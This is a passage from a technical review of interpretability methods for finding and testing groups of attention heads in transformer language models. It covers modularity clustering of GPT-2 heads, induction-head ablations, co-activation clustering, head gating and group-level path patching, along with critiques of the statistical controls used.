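This produced five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, each spanning at least eight of the 12 layers. The result can depend on the order in which the algorithm visits the heads, so Richard Wang ran it with ten random seeds. Nine runs gave five communities and one gave six.

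One community of 30 heads contains the five induction heads, which are the heads whose attention shows the induction pattern most strongly in repeated random text (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10). These five stayed together in every run. Only 5.5 and 6.9 are also Induction Heads in the indirect-object circuit. If we assigned the heads at random to communities of these sizes, five given heads would end up in the same community about once in 440 tries. Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9 also joined the induction heads in every run, but the third Name Mover, 10.0, never did.

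The modularity of the whole division, 0.283, is much less impressive. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, showed that random graphs can have high modularity, because there are so many ways to divide a graph that some of them fit its random fluctuations. McDiarmid and Skerman (2018), in *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs*, say that a division should at least beat the typical modularity of a random graph with the same density of links. They cite the estimate

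$$0.97\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of nodes and $p$ the share of possible links that exist. For 133 heads and 717 links, this gives 0.28.

A random graph could probably be divided into communities about as well as the graph of GPT-2 small's heads. The comparison is rough because the random-graph formula ignores link weights and the rule that heads in the same layer cannot link. Shuffling the links within those constraints and clustering again would give a better comparison. Until someone does this, the modularity is not evidence that GPT-2 small consists of five groups.

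Maximising modularity can also miss small groups. Blondel and colleagues ran their algorithm on a ring of 30 tight clusters with five nodes each. The first pass found all 30, but the final division merged them in pairs because that gave a higher modularity. McDiarmid and Skerman cite a related result: if a separate piece of a graph has fewer than $\sqrt{2m}$ links, where $m$ is the number of links in the whole graph, the division with the highest modularity never splits it, even if it consists of two tight clusters joined by a single link. With 717 links of equal weight, the limit would be about 38. Nine heads can have at most 36 links among themselves, so a separate piece of that size would never be split. This limit makes the method poorly suited to finding groups as small as the three Name Movers.

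### Removing the community with the induction heads

Richard Wang then tested whether the 30-head community matters for copying. The model reads 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. Because the tokens are random, it can predict only the second block, by copying the first. The induction gain is the average prediction loss on the first block minus that on the second. In GPT-2 small the two losses are 12.61 and 0.21 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms), for a gain of 12.40.

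He mean-ablated the community and several parts of it. For each set, he also ablated five control sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

| Heads removed | Number | Induction gain destroyed | Median of controls | Highest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| the other 24 | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
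| 4.11 and the other 24 | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

Removing the whole community raised the loss on the second block to 11.76 and barely changed the loss on the first, so the model had almost stopped copying. Its loss on ordinary text rose by 0.51 nats.

In the table's three middle rows, removing head 4.11 alone does almost nothing, even though it has the highest K-composition score with all five induction heads. Removing the other 24 heads does no more damage than removing some random sets. Yet removing all 25 eliminates 72.9% of the gain, 57.5 percentage points more than the sum of the two separate effects. A head can therefore be important once other heads are gone, even if removing it alone has little effect.

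The likely explanation is that some of the 24 heads also pass the previous token's identity to the induction heads, so they can replace head 4.11. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) offers some support from another model. It reports that removing eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B reduced accuracy on a synthetic induction test from 4.05% to zero, while removing random heads did not reduce it. The drop is only about four percentage points because accuracy was already low.

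But we can't conclude that all 24 heads are backups. Perhaps three of them replace 4.11 and the other 21 do nothing for induction. Richard Wang describes the members outside the five induction heads as individually near-inert, but of these, he reports removing only 4.11 on its own. Removing 4.11 together with each of the 24 in turn would take only 24 more runs and show whether any single head is its main replacement.

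### The same test in larger models

He repeated the experiment in five other models, using communities from each model's own graph. The layer-matched controls have the same number of heads in each layer as the community, while the size-matched controls come from anywhere outside it.

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Layer-matched control | Size-matched control |
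|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

(Values above 100% mean that the model predicted the second block worse than the first. The GPT-2 small controls are new random draws.)

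The evidence is strongest in GPT-2 medium, where the community contains only 12% of the heads and the control ablations do almost no damage. Removing the five strongest induction heads destroys less than 5% of the gain, while removing the rest of the community destroys 75.4%. A search for only the strongest induction heads would therefore have missed most of what the model uses.

The Pythia-2.8B result is harder to interpret. The community contains 43% of all heads, and more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so there aren't enough heads outside it to fill a layer-matched control. Half of each such control (222 of 443 heads) had to come from the community itself, and removing the control destroyed 90.5% of the gain. Removing the size-matched control, which contains only heads from outside the community, destroyed 2.9%. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) also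 draws its controls only from outside the community, but it tests communities of heads that are active together. Induction in Pythia-2.8B clearly depends on heads inside the community. But if removing half of them along with some outside heads is nearly as damaging as removing them all, the experiment provides little evidence about where the group's boundary should be.

In GPT-Neo, ablating even random sets of 32 heads destroyed most of the gain. Richard Wang reports this model as a caveat, not as evidence, and links its fragility to a single dimension that holds 43% of the variation in its residual stream. He left out Pythia-6.9B because his computer didn't have enough memory for the ablation.

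He tested only one community in each model, the one with most of the induction heads, because its function was known in advance. This choice makes success more likely, since in GPT-2 small the five induction heads alone account for 60.8%. A fairer control for the full community would combine the same five heads with 25 random ones. The result for the community without its induction heads partly answers this concern. But he didn't test the function of the other four communities in GPT-2 small, so the experiment can't show that the clustering usually finds functional groups.

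### Two directions pooled over all heads

In the paper's second experiment, Richard Wang looks for directions in the residual stream that all heads share. For a unit direction $v$ and a weight matrix $X$ that reads from or writes to the stream, the squared coupling is $\lVert X^T v\rVert^2 / \lVert X \rVert_F^2$. Wang sums this over the four matrices of every head and over the embedding and unembedding matrices, then finds the ten perpendicular directions with the highest totals. From these he picks the two with the most information about position relative to token identity, because induction depends on position. He then removes both directions from the residual stream before every layer and before the logits.

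The table compares this with removing the two main directions of variation in the model's activations, which he found by principal component analysis (PCA).

| Model | Gain destroyed | Rise in text loss | Gain destroyed, activation PCA | Rise in text loss, activation PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 87.4% | 7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 88.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 86.6% | 3.4 |
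| Pythia-160M | 95.8% | 8.1 | 42.0% | 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 78.0% | 7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 84.5% | 8.2 |

Removing two random directions destroyed at most 3% of the gain in these models. He excluded GPT-Neo because there, random pairs destroyed 60–98%.

An increase of 1.6 nats in text loss means that the model gives the correct next token about a fifth of its former probability, on geometric average. An increase of 9.7 nats divides that probability by about 16,000. For comparison, guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a total loss of 10.8 nats. The deletion therefore ruins text prediction in general in the Pythia models, and it would be surprising if copying survived. The GPT-2 results are better evidence that the directions matter especially for induction, though even in GPT-2 small, text loss rises three times as much as it does when the 30-head community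 is removed.

The Pythia directions also don't come only from the weights. These models have no position embeddings, so Richard Wang estimated the positional information from their activations on random tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, simply removing the two main directions of that estimate destroyed slightly more of the gain (87.9%) and harmed text prediction less (6.5 nats).

This experiment doesn't identify a group of heads, because every head counts equally in the total. It does suggest caution about the communities. If many heads read and write the same few positional directions, they can have high composition scores with each other without exchanging anything specific.

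### What pairwise scores leave out

The main objection to these communities is that they come from pairwise scores, so they may inherit the faults of those scores. One fault is that attention depends on what two writers supply together. Suppose a reader has

$$W_{QK} = u_1 v_1^T + u_2 v_2^T ,$$

where all the vectors have length 1, $u_1$ is perpendicular to $u_2$, and $v_1$ is perpendicular to $v_2$. Head A writes $u_1$ at the query position. If head B writes $v_1$ at the key position, their joint contribution to the attention score is 1, but if B writes $v_2$ it is 0. B's K-composition score with the reader is 0.71 either way, so no list of pairwise scores can tell the two cases apart.

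A map of such triples would be feasible. Each triple consists of a reader, one earlier head on its query side and one on its key side. GPT-2 small has 874,368 of them, about 31 times the number of candidates in the current map. Richard Wang has already calculated the case where the same head writes on both sides.

Clustering can still group heads that have no edge between them. Two previous-token heads in the same layer can't be linked, but if both have edges to the same induction heads, modularity favours putting all of them in one community. This is probably why the community contains both 4.11 and its replacements. The pairwise scores capture these heads' shared connections to later heads, but not their ability to replace each other. The method would have more trouble with heads that interact without sharing any strong connections.

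The communities may also depend on the score used to build the graph. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the composition score and the projection kernel give very different lists of top pairs in GPT-2 small, and the top pairs determine the graph. Clustering a graph built from the projection kernel would show whether the same 30 heads stay together. Merullo and colleagues found the raw composition score too noisy to pick out known connections, and they found no outlier in the K-composition edge from 4.11 to 5.5 even with their more sensitive method. The map, however, ranks 4.11 first among the heads that write into 5.5. Both results could be right if the connection is spread over many of the head's directions instead of one or two.

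The weights show which connections are possible, but not which ones the model uses. For MLP neurons, there is some evidence that connections found in the weights are also used. Pairs with a coupling of at least 0.5 had a median absolute correlation of 0.31 between their activations on ordinary text, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* leaves the corresponding measurement for heads to future work.

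The ablation addresses part of the objection, because its result doesn't depend on how the heads were chosen. Removing these 30 heads from GPT-2 small nearly stops it from copying, and removing matched controls doesn't. The community is therefore jointly necessary for copying, and the damage shows an interaction that can't be seen in any single edge. The experiment doesn't show that the set is minimal, that these heads are sufficient for copying, or that a different division of the graph would have done worse.

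The result also doesn't show that the clustering was necessary. One could test this by skipping the clustering and removing the 25 heads with the highest composition scores into the five induction heads. If that did as much damage as removing the community's 25, a list of edges would have been enough to find the group. Richard Wang did something similar with neurons. Removing the 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 small most strongly coupled to the five induction heads destroyed 19.5% of the induction gain, compared with 0.1% for random neurons.

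## Finding head groups from activity and by ablation

A model's weights are the same for every text, so researchers can't tell from them which heads work together on a particular text. Some therefore group heads that are active on the same texts, then test the groups by ablation. Others search directly for sets of heads that change the output when removed or kept.

### Clustering heads that focus together

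In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, a May 2026 preprint, Yongzhong Xu adapts a method that other researchers had used to group the features of sparse autoencoders:

1. Run the model on 2,000 texts and choose one token position in each. For every head, record the largest attention weight at that position. A high value means that the head concentrates on one token, wherever that token is.
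2. Mark each head +1 on texts where this weight exceeds the head's own median and −1 on the rest. Every head is then "on" for half the texts, so heads differ only in which half.
3. Fit a pairwise Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets. It gives each pair of heads a coupling $J_{ij}$.
4. Divide the heads into clusters by spectral clustering, which splits a graph using the eigenvectors of a matrix built from its links. The strength of a link is $|J_{ij}|$.
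5. Pick one cluster, set the outputs of all its heads to zero, and compare the damage with that from five random sets of the same size.

Xu calls the last step a closure test. In the Ising model, the odds that head $i$ is on depend on the marks $s_j$ of all the other heads:

$$\log \frac{P(s_i = +1)}{P(s_i = -1)} = 2h_i + 2\sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\, s_j ,$$

where $h_i$ is a constant for that head. One logistic regression per head gives the couplings.

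A coupling measures how two heads are related after accounting for the other heads. If heads A and B are correlated only because both tend to focus when head C does, their coupling is near zero. The method can't account for a common cause that isn't a head, such as a feature of the text. In the two standard models, clusters based on mutual information, which ignores the other heads, matched known types of head about twice as well as clusters based on couplings, so accounting for the other heads may not have helped much.

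The table shows five closure tests. OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B are standard models with about a billion parameters. OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many MLPs and a router sends each token to a few of them.

| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Change in loss, controls | Fall in target logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic | 5 in layer 0 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | 1.57 |
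| Pythia, synthetic | 25 in seven layers | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | 0.64 |
| OLMo, natural | 10 in layers 0–1 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | 4.88 |
| Pythia, natural | 9 in layers 0–3 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | 3.00 |
| OLMoE, natural (637 texts) | 22 in eight layers | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | 1.52 |

Removing the five heads in layer 0 of OLMo raised the loss from 9.47 to 11.33, slightly more than the increase of 1.78 from removing all 16 heads in the layer. But we can learn little from this about how the model continues patterns, because it could barely do the task even with every head in place. The synthetic text contains repeated patterns that the model should continue, and it got only 20 of 2,000 answers right, which fell to five without the five heads. Its loss was already close to the 10.8 of a uniform guess, and the ablation disrupted the output enough to make its predictions worse than that.

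The 25 heads in Pythia include 10 of the 13 that Xu had classified as previous-token heads, plus 15 others. They make up 45% of the heads in their seven layers, and removing them does 72% as much damage as removing every head in those layers. Xu calls this result a weak pass.

Five controls are too few. If the community were a random set, it would do more damage than all five controls one time in six, so the p-value can't fall below 0.17. A standard deviation estimated from five numbers is also unreliable. In the OLMo test on natural text, the rise in loss was 36 standard deviations above the controls, but Xu points out that this was partly because the controls happened to be very similar. The Pythia controls on synthetic text were far from independent. They came from the same seven layers, which have only 31 heads outside the community, so any two control sets of 25 must share at least 19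 heads.

For natural text, Xu describes the controls only as random sets of the same size. Both communities lie in the first few layers, so if the controls came from the whole model, the difference could arise because early heads matter more than late ones.

### A falling logit with an unchanged loss

In the Pythia test on natural text, the logit of the correct token fell by 3.00 while the loss rose by only 0.05. Xu suggests that later layers partly rebuild the missing output, and recommends the target logit as the main measure of damage. But for a target token $t$ with logit $z_t$, the loss is

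$$\ell = \log \sum_k e^{z_k} - z_t .$$

If $z_t$ falls by 3.00 on average and the loss rises by 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. The other logits therefore fell almost as far, and the correct token kept nearly the same probability on geometric average. Subtracting 3 from every logit would also lower the target logit by 3, without changing any prediction. The ablation did some harm, because accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, which a uniform shift could not cause, but it did much less harm than one would infer from the target logit alone.

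On natural text, the clusters in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, had no relation to the known types of head. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.006. Xu thought that different routes through the model might involve different combinations of heads, and so sorted the texts into four groups by their routing and fitted a separate Ising model to each. In the largest group, the index rose to 0.191. Ten random divisions of the texts averaged 0.085 and never exceeded 0.151.

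The signal was therefore statistically convincing, but removing the chosen cluster made the model better at predicting text. The loss fell by 0.65 on the texts where the cluster had appeared and by 1.25 on the others. Removing random sets also lowered the loss, but by much less. On the first group of texts, the target logit fell, which would count as damage by the preprint's criteria, although Xu describes the fall as in the wrong direction. Since the loss fell too, the correct token became more probable, so the other logits must have fallen further.

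Xu concludes that these heads mostly add noise. The cluster could also be an estimation error. OLMoE has 256 heads, so each regression estimated 255 couplings from only 637 texts, and only two of the cluster's 22 heads belonged to a known type. Either way, a significant cluster still needs testing.

### Labels, texts and training

The clustering uses no labels, but Xu used labels from an earlier study to select the result. That study had classified heads by the position they attend to, such as the previous token or the first token. Xu chose the number of clusters that gave the best agreement with these labels, then picked a cluster by a score that rewarded having labelled heads of a single type. The five heads in OLMo all attend mainly to their own position. A researcher could have proposed the heads of that type in layer 0 without clustering, and it would be useful to test whether ablating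 them does as much damage as ablating the five.

The closure tests also reused the texts that had produced the clusters, which matters because clusters depend heavily on the text. In the same model, synthetic and natural text gave almost unrelated clusters, with an adjusted Rand index between 0.00 and 0.15.

Measurements during training give another reason not to rely on attention alone. After Pythia had trained on a billion tokens, its previous-token heads already attended to the previous token 74 times as much as to other positions, yet removing them did not harm prediction. After OLMo had trained on two billion tokens, the heads that would later attend to the first token did not yet do so, but removing them lowered accuracy much more than the controls did. Co-activation clustering uses only attention weights, so it could miss heads like those in OLMo or include heads like those in Pythia.

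Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, build graphs from the heads' queries instead. They average each head's query vector over the model's answer to a question, measure how closely two heads vary together across questions, link the most similar pairs, and use the Louvain algorithm to find communities. In Llama-3.2-3B, they ranked heads by how strongly a small change in each head's output would affect the loss. Among the top quarter, 89% had links concentrated in few communities, compared with 37% of the rest.

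Huang and colleagues used these graphs to decide how much to prune from each part of a model, and their pruned models predicted text better than models pruned by other schemes. But the pruning also affected MLPs, and decisions about whole layers helped more than decisions about heads. They did not remove any community as a unit, so the result doesn't show that the communities have functions.

### Minimum sufficient head circuits

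Clustering can only propose sets of heads that resemble or influence each other in the chosen measure. Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, search for sets by their effects. The name stands for a minimum sufficient head circuit, where $K$ is the number of heads that should be enough. Let $M$ be the full model, $B$ a damaged model without the candidate heads, and $S$ a performance score. They want the smallest set $H$ such that, after removing all of $H$ and restoring any $K$ of its heads, the score is at least

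$$S(B) + \varepsilon\,\big[S(M) - S(B)\big] .$$

Any set of exactly $K$ heads satisfies this formula, because restoring all of them gives back the intact model. Chowdhary and colleagues therefore also require the model to perform badly without $H$. The set as a whole is then necessary, and any $K$ of its heads are sufficient.

The score is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained to separate correct statements from incorrect ones, such as "Leslie isn't firing that actress" and the same sentence ending in "actresses". The classifier's input is Gemma-9B's final-layer representation of each statement, reduced to at most five dimensions. The score therefore measures whether the information is present, not whether the model uses it.

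The search has two phases:

1. Remove all the heads in five neighbouring layers at a time. Keep the quarter of the layers that matter most, and make their heads the candidates.
2. Remove all the candidates, then restore a random half of them. Try ten random halves.
3. If the worst of the ten scores below the threshold, discard all the heads in it. Otherwise, halve the number of heads to restore.
4. Repeat until restoring just $K$ heads meets the threshold in every sample.

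The experiments used $K = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, so a group of ten heads counts as "sufficient" if it restores a quarter of the lost score, which is a weak claim. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Task | Intact model | Without the heads in critical layers | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking sums | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Grammar | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Word problems | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

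Guessing would score 0.50.

The requirement that any ten heads suffice also favours heads that can replace one another over heads that form a chain. Suppose head B depends on the output of head A, and the task requires both. A sample that contains A but not B may fail, and the search then discards every head in the sample, including A, even though the task requires it.

Chowdhary and colleagues ran the search 20 times for each task. A few heads appeared in almost every run for grammar and arithmetic, but none did for word problems. The rest of each set varied between runs, which they take as a sign that several different sets can perform the same task. Grammar mostly involved heads in layers 0 to 6, while arithmetic involved heads throughout the model.

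Some of that variation probably comes from the search itself, since each run used batches of only 50 examples. Ten samples also can't establish that every choice of ten heads works, because even a set of 20 heads contains 184,756 subsets of ten. Without a reported comparison with random sets, we don't know how often ten arbitrary heads from the same layers would pass the threshold.

### Causal head gating

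Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, turn the search into an optimisation problem. They multiply the output of each head by a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). The model's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts all the gates together to minimise

$$-\log P(\text{target text} \mid G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i} \sigma^{-1}(G_i) ,$$

where $G_i$ is the gate of head $i$ and $\sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the sigmoid function, rises as the gate opens. (They clip it so that it can't dominate.) The first term favours gates that help the model predict the target text. The second gives every gate a small push, towards 1 if $\lambda$ is positive and towards 0 if it is negative.

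They first fit the gates without the push, then refit them from that result once with each sign of $\lambda$, which gives two values per head, $G^+$ and $G^-$. If a head makes no difference, its gate moves in the direction of the push both times.

| Role of the head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating: the task needs it | near 1 | near 1 | $G^-$ |
| Interfering: the task goes better without it | near 0 | near 0 | $1 - G^+$ |
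| Irrelevant: no effect | near 1 | near 0 | $G^+(1 - G^-)$ |

Because all the gates change together, each head's role depends on which others are on. If two identical heads can each do the job alone, the method can close one gate when the push is towards 0, but must then leave the other open. It labels the head with the open gate facilitating and the other irrelevant, and another run could reverse the labels. A facilitating head is therefore necessary only within the set of heads that one run kept. A head that is necessary in the whole model should be facilitating in every run.

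Nam and colleagues fitted the gates ten times for each task and model, with different random seeds. The table gives the percentage of heads with a facilitation score of at least 0.5.

| Task | Llama 3.2 1B: all ten runs | At least one run | Llama 3.1 8B: all ten runs | At least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.2% | 72.1% | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 3.9% | 56.6% | 18.7% | 60.3% |
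| Mathematics | 38.3% | 81.1% | 25.3% | 75.0% |

Repeated runs find different sets of heads, but the sets overlap more than chance would predict. For syntax, each run found about a quarter of heads to be facilitating, on average. If each run had picked a quarter at random, about 95% of heads would have appeared in at least one run and practically none in every run.

Nam and colleagues conclude that models contain several sufficient sets with little overlap, and that many heads have no fixed role. Mathematics seems to allow fewer such sets, perhaps because it needs more of the model. The low overlap could also arise because different runs end at different imperfect solutions by chance. One could check this by testing whether the sets from two runs each preserve performance on new text on their own.

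The scores predicted the effects of ablation. Starting from the gates in $G^+$, switching off facilitating heads made the target text less probable, switching off irrelevant heads changed little, and switching off interfering heads made it more probable.

A variant of the method separates two ways of performing the same task. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct can produce plurals from ten examples or from an instruction. Nam and colleagues trained the gates on five other tasks to preserve one format and disrupt the other, then tested them on plurals. With gates trained to preserve the example format, accuracy with examples fell only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%. With gates trained to preserve the instruction format, accuracy with examples fell to 0%, but accuracy with instructions also fell, to 21%. The model uses partly different heads for the two formats, although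 some of those heads also seem to help with the task itself.

### Adding heads one at a time

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) score sets of heads on both removal and restoration. Their prompts contain 200 symbols, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, and they measure how the count changes the logit difference between two unrelated words, "various" and "successful". They build a set one head at a time, scoring each possible set by the average of two measures: how much of the count's effect disappears when they zero the heads, and how closely they can reproduce the effect by patching in the heads' average outputs from prompts with the opposite count.

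In Pythia-410M, the size of the set depended on the order of the symbols. Removing one head eliminated 91% of the effect when the Bs came first, but removing 12 heads, the most the search allowed, eliminated only 66% when the Cs came first. When the symbols were in random order, the search also found different sets. The two least similar of the three sets contained nine distinct heads in total and shared five of them.

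The method can detect some interactions between heads because it measures each new head together with those already in the set. But it first narrows the model's 384 heads to 48 candidates by testing each head alone, which may exclude a backup head that has no effect while the main head works.

### What a sound group ablation needs

Ablation code has to remove the intended heads. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), Juli Huang found an existing program that zeroed part of an attention layer's output after the output matrix had mixed the heads. In GPT-2 small, its results had a correlation of only 0.06 with those of a correct ablation, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

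A sound test also needs many random control sets, matched to the chosen set by layer. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied sets of 100 heads in a model that processes images and text. They forced each set to attend to one part of an image and measured how far this steered the answer. The layer-matched random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so a chosen set could look useless or impressive depending on which random set it was compared with. If $b$ of $R$ random sets do at least as well as the chosen one, the p-value is $(b+1)/(R+1)$. The smallest possible value is 0.048 with 20 controls and 0.004 with 250.

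Researchers must also remove each control set in the same way as the group. Juli Huang compared five heads with 1,000 random sets, but calculated each set's effect by averaging the effects of removing its heads one at a time. This needs no extra runs, but it ignores interactions between heads, so it can't show whether the five heads work as a group. If a group contains most of the heads in its layers, as the weight-based community in Pythia-2.8B does, too few other heads remain in those layers to form a separate control set matched by layer.

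The choice of replacement value can change the conclusion of an ablation experiment. Zeroing is the crudest option. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) repeats the objection that mean ablation also removes variation the model may need. Resampling instead inserts a real activation from another input.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives an example of such a reversal. With resampling, circuits in every model performed slightly better on the kind of input they had been extracted from. This advantage was not statistically significant with mean ablation, and it vanished or changed direction with zero ablation. Other results depend less on the ablation method. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks possible backup heads in GPT-2 small by a conditional test and by single ablations. Across zero, mean, resampled and random Gaussian values, a known backup had a 94–97%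 chance of outranking another head in the conditional ranking, compared with 60–75% in the single-ablation ranking.

Removing a group and keeping only that group can also lead to different conclusions. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a Llama model kept much of its accuracy when all heads outside one set were zeroed, but removing that set did comparatively little damage. The other heads might have been able to do the same job, or some of them might have interfered with it.

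Accuracy alone can hide damage. GPT-2 small answered none of Juli Huang's arithmetic questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its score. It got 99.5% of the copying questions right, and ablating a head could greatly reduce the probability of those answers without changing them. The log-probability of the right answer can reveal the damage in both cases. So can a logit difference, which, unlike a single logit, isn't affected when all the logits shift together. Reporting accuracy as well shows whether the change was large enough to change the model's answers.

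Researchers should choose heads on one set of inputs and measure how much removing them hurts performance on another. The strongest test uses a different kind of input. Li and colleagues selected eight heads in Pythia-410M using only strings of symbols, then removed them on a task in ordinary English, where the model judged which of two claims had more supporting reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of heads matched by size and layer.

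A group that passes all these tests may still be important for everything the model does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits for six tasks in five models, using new examples and random controls of the same size and composition. Removing most circuits did more damage than removing their controls. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on the task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points with a second method of finding circuits. These circuits share many MLPs, so groups of heads alone might be more specific. Juli Huang's five heads affected copying more than arithmetic, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it shrank when she repeated the test with more examples.

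Kadir and Sonntag checked for general damage more directly. They blocked heads from attending to an image, measured how much the probability of the right answer dropped, and subtracted the drop for an unrelated image. They also tested sets they expected to be disruptive in general, including whole layers and random sets of up to 400 heads. None of these scored above 0.025, while their best set of 100 heads scored about 0.125.

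## Information flow between head groups

To test whether one group of heads sends information to another, researchers have to block only the connections between the two. Ablating the first group removes it from the whole model, so it can't show which later heads the group affects.

### Cutting every path between two groups

Path patching can be extended to measure information flow between groups of heads. Let $S$ be a set of sending heads and $R$ a set of receiving heads in later layers. The two runs are the same as for a single edge, except that the first replaces the outputs of all heads in $S$ with their outputs on the altered prompt, and the second replaces the inputs of all heads in $R$ with those recorded in the first run.

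The fall in the output is the strength of the group-level edge, $E(S,R)$. Comparing it with the single edges gives the interaction:

$$I(S,R) = E(S,R) - \sum_{s \in S}\sum_{r \in R} E(\{s\},\{r\}) .$$

Wang and colleagues treated the three Name Movers as a joint receiver but always used a single head as the sender. The group-level edge also allows a set of senders, so one measurement covers all 12 edges from the four S-Inhibition Heads to the three Name Movers. When the receivers are in different layers, the measurement misses effects that pass from earlier receivers to later ones, because the second run holds the later receivers' inputs fixed.

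Suppose heads A and B can each trigger heads C and D, and either C or D is enough to produce the output. Four edges connect the senders to the receivers, and patching removes the output only if it cuts all four. Patching both edges from A has no effect because B still triggers C and D, and patching both edges into C has no effect because D still produces the output.

The table compares this arrangement with one where all four edges are necessary. Noising cuts edges in the intact model, and denoising restores them after all four have been cut.

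| Arrangement | Test | Each edge | Sum of the four | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one edge suffices | noising | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any one edge suffices | denoising | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| All four needed | noising | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| All four needed | denoising | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The joint effect is 1 in every row, while the sum of the individual effects is 0 or 4. As with heads, a joint effect larger than the sum under noising suggests that the groups can replace one another, and a smaller one suggests dependence between them.

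An edge-by-edge search would keep only the interchangeable edge it tested last, as with OR gates. Depending on the testing order, it could return four circuits with no edge in common, which could easily be mistaken for four mechanisms.

### Different edges for the same task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a June 2026 preprint, tests whether circuits with different edges compute different things. Its main task is copying. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. The task stays the same throughout, but the words all come from either one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common in the model's training text, or a control mixture.

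The researchers used ACDC, an algorithm that deletes edges one at a time as long as the output barely changes. They ran it three times for each of the five conditions in five Pythia models, with newly generated prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits. In the table, overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either. The last two columns show how much accuracy rises when one condition's other edges are added to a core of edges found in all five conditions.

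| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Gain, own condition | Gain, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

Word frequency affects which edges the search keeps, but hardly more than repeating the search does. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three runs for a condition. Yet circuits from one run worked about as well on another run's prompts as on prompts from their own run.

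Each condition's added edges helped almost as much on other conditions as on that condition, while an equal number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01–0.03. As in the four-edge example, the core seems to lack something that any of several sets of edges can supply.

The preprint describes the added edges as those found in only one condition, but this does not seem to match its results. In all five models, the gain on a circuit's own condition equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. We would expect this if the test had added back every edge outside the core. If it did, the test shows that whole circuits transfer between conditions, which is still useful, but it provides little evidence about the rarest edges. Edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model except the smallest.

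Transfer is also asymmetric. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common ones, but circuits from common words reached only 71.7% on rare ones. The preprint attributes this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Results on a second task, subject–verb agreement, support that explanation, since rare-word circuits were not consistently larger there and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Still, a circuit extracted from common words can be a poor guide to rare ones even if the model handles both in the same way.

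Two further experiments strengthen the claim of a single mechanism. The researchers swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the swapped-in prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as with swaps within a band.

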